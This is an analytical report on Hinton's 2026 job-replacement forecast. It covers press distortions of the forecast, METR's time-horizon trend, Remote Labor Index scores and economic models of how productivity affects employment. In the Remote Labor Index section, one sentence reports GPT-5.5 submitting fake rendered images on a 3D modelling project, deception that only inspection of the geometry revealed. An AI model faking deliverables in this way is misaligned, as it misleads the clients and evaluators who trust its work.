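# Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace many more jobs in 2026

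## What did Hinton predict, and when?

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the founders of the methods behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). On 28 December 2025 he told presenter Jake Tapper on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) that AI would be able to replace many jobs in 2026. He did not say how many people would lose their jobs that year, though some press coverage did. The forecast has since circulated in several versions, some with the wrong date.

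Hinton researches neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples by strengthening some connections and weakening others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in its *Press release* (2024) that he and John Hopfield of Princeton University would share that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton's contribution was the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to recognise characteristic features in a set of data and can produce new examples of the same kind. He also worked part-time at Google for a decade. When he left in 2023, CNN reported that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and job losses were already one of them. His expertise in how the technology works is relevant because the dated part of his forecast is about technology.

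### The date of the interview

According to CNN's transcript, the program aired on Sunday, 28 December 2025, at 9 a.m. Eastern time. Tapper devoted the whole hour to AI.

The January date probably comes from outlets that picked up the interview around the new year. In *Godfather of AI Warns That It Will Replace Many More Jobs This Year*, written for the technology site Futurism, Landymore celebrated the end of 2025 and then said only that the interview took place "on Sunday". Anyone reading that in the second week of January would naturally have assumed a Sunday in 2026. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity site, published its version on 2 January. Ten days later, Jason Ma (2026) wrote a Fortune story about Hinton's views on unemployment and profits, based on a *Financial Times* interview from the year before, so a second set of 2025 remarks reached readers under a January date. Hinton is not on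 CNN's guest lists for *State of the Union* (2026) on 11 or 18 January.

The error shifts the forecast's date by a few weeks at most and doesn't change what Hinton predicted. The main problem is that it can make one interview look like two.

### What he said about 2026

In *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, an essay for *Time* earlier in December, Hinton (2025) had called 2025 a pivotal year for AI. He pointed to progress in capabilities, record investment and a dawning awareness that the benefits might come with huge problems. Tapper reminded him of the remark and asked what we would see in 2026. Hinton answered in nine short sentences without mentioning the year, so the 2026 date comes from Tapper's question.

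Hinton first said that AI was already extremely good and would get even better, which is too vague to test. He then made his main forecast: "We're going to see it having the capabilities to replace many, many jobs." This describes what AI will be able to do, as does his next sentence. There he said that AI was "already able" to replace jobs in call centres, as of the end of 2025, and was "going to be able" to replace many others.

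The forecast is hard to score because Hinton gave no number and named only one other field, software engineering. He also did not say whether AI must be able to do most of a job's tasks or all of them for the job to count as replaceable.

He based his forecast on how fast AI has been improving. Every seven months or so, he said, AI becomes able to do tasks "about twice as long". In coding, for example, he said it had gone from doing a minute's worth of work to doing whole projects of about an hour. He did not name a source for the rate, but it matches the one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

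The most dramatic prediction in Hinton's answer was about the years after 2026. He said that "in a few years' time" AI would be able to do software projects that take months, and that such projects would then need very few people. This was his only statement in the reply about how many workers would be needed, and it was limited to software and loosely dated.

His own numbers support the later date. A one-hour task in December 2025, doubling in length every seven months, becomes two hours by late July 2026 and a little over three by the end of the year. METR (2026) counts a working month as 167 hours. Reaching that from one hour takes between seven and eight doublings, or a little over four years, which means spring 2030. His one-hour figure was low, since METR put the best model it had measured at nearly five hours, but starting from five hours still puts month-long projects at about the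 end of 2028, well after 2026.

In the *Time* essay, Hinton wrote that AI will likely "replace most jobs" that consist of mundane intellectual labour, but he set no date for that either.

### How the coverage changed the claim

Most outlets quoted Hinton correctly but made mistakes in the text around the quotation. In *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*, published in Fortune on the afternoon of the broadcast, Ma (2025) quoted him on call centres and other jobs but misread the seven-month trend as meaning that AI can do in minutes a coding project that used to take an hour. Baab (2025) made the same mistake in Quartz, writing in *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning* that every several months models finish their tasks in half the time.

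Hinton was talking about AI completing longer tasks, not working faster. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a task's length is the time a human expert needs for it, a gauge of its difficulty. The AI is typically several times faster than the human on tasks it completes, whatever their length. The distinction between length and speed matters for jobs because a tool that does the same one-hour tasks in half the time cannot do any new work. If its limit moves from one-hour to two-hour tasks, it can do work it used to fail at, and that change might lead an employer to wonder whether the position is necessary.

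Other writers reported Hinton's claim about what AI would be able to do as a prediction of what would happen. Alleyne (2025), in *A Stark Warning* for eWeek, wrote that Hinton had predicted that millions of jobs could disappear by 2026. Tapper, not Hinton, spoke of millions of jobs in the broadcast, in his introduction to the interview. Alleyne also cited a forecast of 85 million jobs lost worldwide by 2026, which Alleyne attributed to the World Economic Forum, and wrote that it bore out Hinton's prediction, although Hinton had given no number.

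Smaller changes of wording have the same effect. Hinton said that AI was able to replace jobs in call centres, but Alleyne wrote that it had already replaced them. Red Hot Cyber quoted him as saying that AI "will replace other jobs as well", omitting "able to", perhaps in translation. SlashGear's *'Godfather Of AI' Has A Grim Prediction For Jobs In 2026* dated the interview correctly and got the sentence on task length right, but reported him as saying that AI is already replacing call centre workers.

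Some coverage also changed the dates. Storyboard18's headline moved the shrinking of software engineering jobs forward to 2026. *AI Job Losses Could Accelerate By 2026, Geoffrey Hinton Warns*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, described widespread losses "within the next two years" and said Hinton named administrative roles alongside call centres. Neither detail is in CNN's transcript, and nor is the article's closing quotation, in which Hinton calls people silly for claiming to know what will happen. The quotation may come from another interview.

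These writers were right that Hinton expects AI to put a great many people out of work, but wrong to attach that view to 2026. Ma noted that Hinton had told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that AI would create massive unemployment, and had told Bloomberg in October that big companies were betting on massive job replacement.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The coverage ran together three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

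Hinton's prediction was about capability. He said that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to do the work of many more jobs. The best evidence for or against this comes from tests that give AI the assignments people in an occupation actually do and have judges compare the results with a professional's. Scores on isolated tasks are weaker evidence. METR gives several reasons why even a model that manages eight-hour tasks could not automate every job. Its test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They need little background knowledge, so the model should be compared with a new hire rather than someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

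Reliability is another difficulty. METR's usual measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. But METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The replacement claim is that employers would actually use AI in place of many more workers during 2026. Testing it requires workplace evidence that employers closed jobs or left them empty because software now does the work, and that about the same amount of work still gets done. An employer's announcement is some evidence, but a company may name AI as the reason for cuts it would have made anyway.

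AI's ability to do a task does not show that it has replaced workers. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, combined estimates of what language models could do in theory with records of what people use them for, giving more weight to automated uses. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but real-world use affected only 33%, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption potential*. Even the 33% does not measure how many workers were replaced, since a programmer can finish a task sooner with AI and still have a job.

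The total-employment claim is that AI would reduce the number of people in work across the economy. National statistics show how many people have jobs, but testing the claim also requires an estimate of how many would have had jobs without AI. That estimate is hard to make because interest rates, trade and the age of the population also affect employment. Employers could replace many workers with AI without reducing total employment if those workers found other jobs, and a recession could cut employment sharply in a year when AI replaced hardly anyone.

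### Exposed occupations and hiring slowdowns

Much of the research on AI and work sorts occupations by exposure. An occupation is exposed if current AI could do or speed up a large share of its tasks. Researchers typically list a job's tasks, rate how far AI could handle each, and combine the ratings. In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published a worldwide index of this kind. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) summarises the results. About 25% of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the most exposed group. Clerical and digital roles rank highest.

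A job can be exposed to AI without being lost. The ILO said in *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* that exposed jobs are most likely to change rather than disappear. In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review similarly suggested in *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Tapper confused exposure with job losses on the programme that carried Hinton's interview. He introduced his next guest by saying that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study had found that AI could replace a tenth of the US workforce right now. Alleyne described what appears to be the same research as finding that AI can handle nearly 12% of the tasks tied to the US labour market. That is a very different finding, because if those tasks are spread thinly across all jobs, AI might do them without replacing any workers.

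In a hiring slowdown, employers cut jobs by leaving posts unfilled, without dismissing anyone. If 150 people leave a company of 1,000 in a year, to retire or work elsewhere, and it hires only 90, it ends the year with 940 employees and has laid off nobody. A count of layoffs would miss those 60 lost jobs. The loss falls on applicants, many of them young, who don't appear in any company's announcement because they never had the job.

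Data from the US government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey can distinguish the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* lists hires, quits, and layoffs and discharges as separate series. The bureau counts these over the whole month, but it counts job openings only on the last business day. Hires can drop without jobs vanishing, because when fewer people quit, there are fewer posts to refill. The test is whether hires have fallen below the number of people leaving.

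Press reports often blur this distinction too. Alleyne cited a survey in which 66% of chief executives planned either to dismiss staff or to keep their teams the same size in 2026. The 66% therefore combines firms that would cut jobs with firms that would cut none.

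## How fast did AI's ability to do long tasks grow?

The seven-month figure that Hinton quoted comes from "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (now titled "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks"), which Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR published in March 2025. They found that the length of task the best models could do had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That rate was probably out of date by the time Hinton repeated it, like his one-hour starting point.

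### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa's team began with 170 tasks, nearly all in software or machine learning, that a computer can score automatically. The shortest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four files. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute one is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, given only examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

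The team then timed skilled professionals doing the tasks. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, calculated as a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Next, the team ran each model about eight times on every task, counted each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

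p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task's length equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

Finally, Kwa's team plotted the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The line's slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for the company's o3, released in 2025.

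A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely give GPT-5 the first group of tasks, but would first have to work out which tasks those were.

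### How long until AI can do a month's work?

If the doubling time stays constant, the time horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. Rearranging the formula gives a wait of d × log2(H/H0) months for any target H. For Hinton's figures and a 167-hour working month, that is 7 × 7.4, or about 52 months. Counting from March 2025, when METR published its paper, gives July 2029. Kwa's team extrapolated the same trend and gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

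Hinton's "hour" fits March 2025 too. The best model in METR's original results was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 56 minutes. The later figure of nearly five hours is for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its results on 19 December 2025, nine days before the broadcast. That estimate was uncertain, with a confidence interval from just under two hours to 21 hours, partly because only 14 of METR's tasks were eight hours or longer.

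The doubling time also seemed to have shortened. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, or between six and seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days, about three months, for those released since 2024. The change of tasks accounts for some of this drop, since the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. Even on the old set, though, recent models improved faster than Hinton said.

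A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

### What METR measured in 2026

In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisited a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had made in January. She had calculated that the long-run trend would give the best model a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for faster growth and guessed 24. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that number literally, because the interval around it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly reached the limit of the test, and METR had too few very long tasks to tell how much further it could go. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable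 with its existing tasks.

In the next update, on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. That figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR had added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

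| METR's result published | Model | 50% time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | Original 170 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original 170 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original 170 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Enlarged set of 228 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | New set with longer tasks |

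The rows are not strictly comparable because the tasks changed. Still, if the horizon had doubled every seven months from its December 2025 level, it would have reached only about 14 hours by late November 2026, roughly half of what METR found. The December and November measurements alone imply a doubling about every four and a half months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but much faster than every seven.

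A working month is only 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long software tasks in about nine and a half months, in September 2027. At Hinton's rate, it would take 18 months, until about June 2028.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the September 2027 date by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is little more than one doubling. An error in the doubling time would move the date more, and ErnestScribbler identifies one possible cause that the available data cannot rule out. If more skilled people did the harder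 tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the longest tasks would be affected most.

The trend could change even if it has been measured correctly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, estimates a task's difficulty for AI separately from the time a person needs to do it. Going from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller step for a model than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, so past doublings are weak evidence about the next few.

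### The Remote Labor Index

METR's tasks are exercises with automatic scoring. For evidence closer to paid work, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real projects in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product that a professional made. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large ones pull the average up to 28.9 hours and $633.

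An AI agent (a model with tools that let it work on a project by itself) gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed marking schemes but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards. Evaluators who made the overall judgement agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

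In October 2025, two months before Hinton's interview, the best agent completed only 2.5% of these projects to a client's satisfaction. METR's time horizons were already hours long by then.

The rate rose quickly in 2026. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. US export controls had cut Fable 5's evaluation short after 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

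The jump in July came partly from better models and partly from a new set-up, in which a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more, and $50 for the other models. The scores therefore reflect the set-up as well as the models, but this hardly matters for Hinton's claim, since an employer can buy the whole set-up.

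The index and METR's horizon can be roughly checked against each other. In October 2025, the best model METR had tested was GPT-5, and the median freelance project was about five times as long as its horizon. On METR's curve, a model has roughly a 20% chance of completing a task that long, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, the longest horizon was more than twice the length of the median project. The curve then gives a chance of about two-thirds, and the best agent completed 41.3%. AI still did worse on freelance work than METR's curve would predict, but the shortfall was proportionally much smaller.

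新智元 reports that on the freelance projects, unlike in coding, taking humans longer did not mean a project was harder for AI, so length may not explain what AI still can't do. The larger obstacles seem to be operating specialist software and judging the result the way a client would. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI as the evaluator, the AI overrated GPT-5.5's work nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake rendered images, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

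### From long tasks to whole jobs

A 27-hour horizon should be treated as much less than the three-plus days of professional work it suggests, given METR's warnings about applying its results to jobs. Some of the difference can be estimated.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the task lengths at which models succeeded 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of between four and a half and seven hours. Some work needs a 98% success rate, and extending the same curve that far gives a horizon of between about ten minutes and half an hour. That last estimate is only illustrative, because METR does not have enough tasks to measure such high success rates with confidence.

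But the shortfall may not last long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that 80% reliability lagged 50% reliability by about two doublings, which was 14 months at the old rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lag is a little over seven months. A model that often fails can also do useful work where its output is easy to check, as with code that has good automatic tests, because someone can discard the failures.

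Lack of context matters at least as much. METR tested models on a small set of real changes to its own software and compared them with outside contractors and the staff who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff, and the models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to the newest models, a task that takes an outsider 27 hours would take an experienced employee about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The employee's time is the relevant figure for employers considering whether they can do without that employee.

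The software focus is harder to correct for. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR reports similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The doubling time may therefore apply to other occupations, but the 27-hour horizon almost certainly does not.

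Unclear goals are another difficulty. Kwa's team rated its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models were improving at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

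Evidence from inside companies suggests that these discounts compound. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own work with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's. Naam was testing extrapolations, so the ratios do not mean that METR's measured results are wrong by that much, but they do show that a horizon from tidy tasks can greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave its own staff's tasks to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

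The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems because its projects are real and mostly outside software. But Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labour or dealing with other people, and work whose results can't be judged right away. Freelancers also write quotes, ask clients to clarify briefs and handle complaints, and employees have to work with colleagues and a manager as well. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers, let alone the same share of office workers.

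Hinton's claim about AI's capabilities still held up well in 2026. AI's ability to do self-contained computer work grew faster than he said it would, and it is fair to say that AI could now do "many more" of the jobs of freelancers who sell finished projects of this kind. The case is much weaker for salaried jobs that depend on inside knowledge, other people and unclear goals. AI can do larger pieces of those jobs than it could in December 2025, but neither METR's tests nor the freelance projects show that it can do an entire job.

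## Why would more capable AI mean fewer jobs?

AI can learn to do longer tasks without putting anyone out of work. An occupation shrinks only if employers find AI cheaper than staff and customers don't respond to lower prices by buying much more. Total employment falls only if the people who lose their jobs also fail to find new ones. Hinton expects all of this to happen, and gave his reasons in several other interviews in 2025.

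### From muscles to minds

Hinton made the argument at length in June 2025 on *The Diary of a CEO*, a podcast hosted by Steven Bartlett. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he thinks AI is more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution than like cash machines, the usual counterexample to his view. When cash machines arrived, many bank tellers kept their jobs and moved on to more interesting work. But nobody can have a job digging ditches by hand now, he said, because a machine does it so much better, and AI will do the same to "mundane intellectual labor". When Bartlett suggested that the Industrial Revolution had replaced muscles and that AI was replacing intelligence, Hinton agreed and compared a talent for routine mental work to having strong muscles, which are no longer worth much.

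Hinton thinks AI can reduce the number of jobs without doing a whole job by itself, because he expects one person with an AI assistant to do work that used to take ten. When Bartlett quoted the saying that a human using AI will take your job, Hinton agreed, but said that in many jobs employers would need far fewer of those humans.

People who lost physical jobs to machines could look for mental work. If AI takes over mental work too, it is hard to see what people would move to next. When Bartlett asked what remained, Hinton suggested some kinds of creativity, but only "for a while".

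### Who profits from replacing workers

Hinton thought employers would replace workers with AI for financial reasons. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reported on Hinton's interview with Bloomberg TV on 31 October 2025. Hinton said that the obvious way to make money from AI, apart from charging for chatbots, was to replace workers with something cheaper. Asked whether the investment could pay off without destroying jobs, he said he believed it couldn't: "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor." Analysts expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon alone to raise their capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in the following fiscal year.

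This is good evidence of a motive, but investors often lose their bets. The claim that AI can be profitable only by replacing people also seems too strong. Hinton told Bartlett that AI could make doctors five times as efficient and that patients would happily use the extra care. A hospital in that position would have good reason to buy AI and keep all its doctors.

Even if AI companies had to recover their investment by replacing workers, that might not require mass unemployment. In November 2025 Hinton put the investment in data centres and chips at roughly a trillion dollars. If the companies wanted that back within five years and charged half the salary of each $100,000-a-year worker they replaced, they would need to replace four million people, or 2% to 3% of the US workforce. Running costs, profits and further investment would raise that number, but some of the workers would be in other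 countries.

"Rich people are going to use AI to replace workers," Hinton told the *Financial Times* in September 2025, as Ma reported in Fortune. He predicted massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits, which would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". He blamed the capitalist system for this, not AI. He similarly told Bloomberg that AI would do tremendous good in health care and education and that the trouble lay in "how we organize society". His forecast about who gains therefore depends partly on politics, since a government could tax the profits and share them out.

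### What Hinton said about jobs in 2026

A Fortune article dated 16 August 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore), reports Hinton predicting mass unemployment, but he made the remarks in November 2025. Fortune first published the article on 4 December 2025 as *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025). The August version has a new headline and a few added dates but the same quotations, which come from Hinton's discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. The National (2025) covered that discussion on 19 November. Ma's (2025) report of the *Financial Times* interview, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, also seems to have been redated, to January 2026.

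Fore also made Hinton sound more certain than the quotation does, by writing that Hinton considered the predictions of Gates and Musk likely. Hinton told Sanders that massive unemployment seemed very likely "to a large number of people". But Hinton had already predicted this himself to the *Financial Times*, so Fore was roughly right about his opinion. The article's figure of nearly 100 million US jobs at risk comes from a report by Sanders, not from Hinton, and Sanders based it partly on estimates generated by ChatGPT.

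Hinton made new remarks about jobs on 6 October 2026, in an interview with Nayeema Raza for *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. The Chinese business site Huxiu summarised them in *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), mostly in paraphrase and mixed with the writer's own commentary, so his exact wording is uncertain. He said that plumbing should be a good choice for about the next ten years, because manual work in cramped and varied places is still much harder for machines than handling language or code. He joked that AI would host a podcast before it became a good plumber. He did not think that empathy would protect jobs, because in some medical tests people had found the AI's answers more patient and empathetic than a doctor's. He also thought that young people who refuse to use AI because of its risks were making a mistake.

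In Huxiu's summary, Hinton gave no number or date for job losses. He warned that there may be only a year or two left to prepare regulation and safety measures.

He also described using GPT, OpenAI's model, to revisit an algorithm he had worked on 30 years earlier. In the past, he would have discussed the idea with a graduate student, who would have written the code and come back with results a week later. GPT found a problem with his idea, suggested an experiment, ran it and had results within minutes. Whether professors who work like this will want fewer students depends on how many more experiments they want to run.

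### When cheaper work means more work

Hinton gave Bartlett the example of his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to spend 25 minutes reading a letter and composing a reply. Now she scans the letter into a chatbot, checks what it writes and occasionally tells it to revise, which takes five minutes. Hinton concluded that she can answer five times as many letters, so the service needs "five times fewer of her".

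His arithmetic is right. If she spent eight hours answering letters, she could once answer 19 and can now answer 96, so a fifth of the staff could handle the same number of letters. But this is a family anecdote, and Hinton did not say that the health service had dismissed anybody. He also assumed that the number of complaints would stay the same. That seems reasonable, since people write in because something has gone wrong, and faster replies give them no reason to complain more.

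Hinton said health care itself is different because it is "much more elastic". If doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price, and he sees almost no limit to how much people would use.

Economists measure this difference by the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly the quantity people buy responds to price changes. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 0.5%. If it is 0, people buy the same amount whatever the price.

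Suppose AI raises the output of each hour of work by a factor a, and the price falls in step, to 1/a of what it was. With an elasticity of e, customers then buy a^e times as much. Each unit takes only 1/a as much labour as before, so the labour needed, as a share of the original amount, is:

L = a^e × (1/a) = a^(e−1)

For a fivefold rise in productivity, like the niece's, this gives:

| Elasticity (e) | Quantity sold, compared with before | Labour needed, compared with before |
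|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45% |
| 1 | 5 times | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224% |

The number of jobs falls when the elasticity is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. The niece's letters are in the top row. Hinton's health care example fits an elasticity of exactly 1, because patients would get five times as much care from the same number of doctors for the same total spending.

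Hinton then said that "most jobs, I think, are not like that". His whole argument depends on this claim, and he offered no evidence for it. The claim is plausible for payroll, compliance forms and complaint letters, which organisations produce because they have to. It is much less obvious for software, design, legal advice or research, because many people would buy more of these at a fifth of the price.

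The formula is a simplification, and some of what it omits strengthens Hinton's case. For example, prices may fall by less than costs. Suppose a company passes on only half of its savings, so its price falls by 40% instead of 80%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the company then needs only 43% of its original labour, rather than the 224% shown in the table. Hinton's forecast of a huge rise in profits suggests that he expects companies to keep much of the savings. If he is right about that, fewer jobs would survive even where demand is elastic.

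Other omissions weaken his case. The formula counts hours of work, and employers could cut hours without cutting people. Fore notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects AI to lead to a four-day week. Moving from five days to four would avoid job losses from a 20% fall in the labour needed, but the niece and her colleagues would have to work one day a week to avoid them. The formula also covers only one line of work at a time. A health service that saves money on letters can spend it on nurses, so employment may fall in one occupation and rise in another.

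### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In Hinton's account, the niece's job seems to consist almost entirely of answering letters. But the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, that most jobs are "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". The Booth article criticizes forecasters' tendency to predict employment from what AI can do, without asking whether the task can be separated from the rest of the job or what happens to the remaining work.

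The tasks left to people limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI speeds up a share s of the working week by a factor k, the productivity of the job as a whole rises by:

a = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If the niece spent only half her week on letters, and the other half on phone calls and meetings that AI could not help with, writing letters five times faster would make her 1.67 times as productive overall. Even if the letters took no time, her productivity would only double. With a fixed number of complaints, the service would need 60% of its original staff, compared with 20% when letters were the entire job. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, it would need 77%.

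That is a much smaller loss, but three people could still do the work of five, even though AI had not taken over anybody's whole job. To show that nobody would lose their job, a critic also has to argue that the remaining tasks can't be shared out among fewer people, or that demand would grow enough to keep everyone busy. Garicano and his co-authors' phrase "must be performed together" suggests the first argument, which is more convincing for a job in which one person has to know a case from start to finish than for a department in which any clerk can pick up any letter.

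Huang relies on the second. In July 2026 he told an audience at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, that the story about AI destroying jobs was "exactly backwards". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that each job has a purpose involving many tasks, and that the purpose remains even if AI takes over some of the tasks. Huang expects every job to change and "a whole bunch of new jobs" to appear.

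Huang's example was radiology, a profession that Hinton had expected AI to overtake. Huang said hospitals have a long backlog of patients, so if AI helps them admit more people, they will need more radiologists and nurses. But these jobs are protected by the backlog. A job can have a purpose and several tasks and still need fewer people once the backlog is gone, as in a complaints department that has answered all its letters. Huang's distinction between tasks and jobs is sound, but it doesn't support his conclusion that AI will create jobs overall unless most work has a backlog like health care's. He also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on.

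Bundling should also protect jobs less as AI improves. If AI could speed up 90% of the niece's week instead of half, the service would need 28% of its staff to handle the same complaints. AI's growing abilities in 2026 matter to this argument mainly because they increase the share of work that AI can speed up.

### Would AI take the new jobs too?

Even if many occupations shrink, people may find work that did not exist before. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects. Automation moves existing tasks from people to machines (displacement), but new technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines (reinstatement). Demand for workers can hold up if reinstatement keeps pace with displacement, but this is not guaranteed. They found that in the United States, displacement had sped up and reinstatement had slowed over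 the previous three decades.

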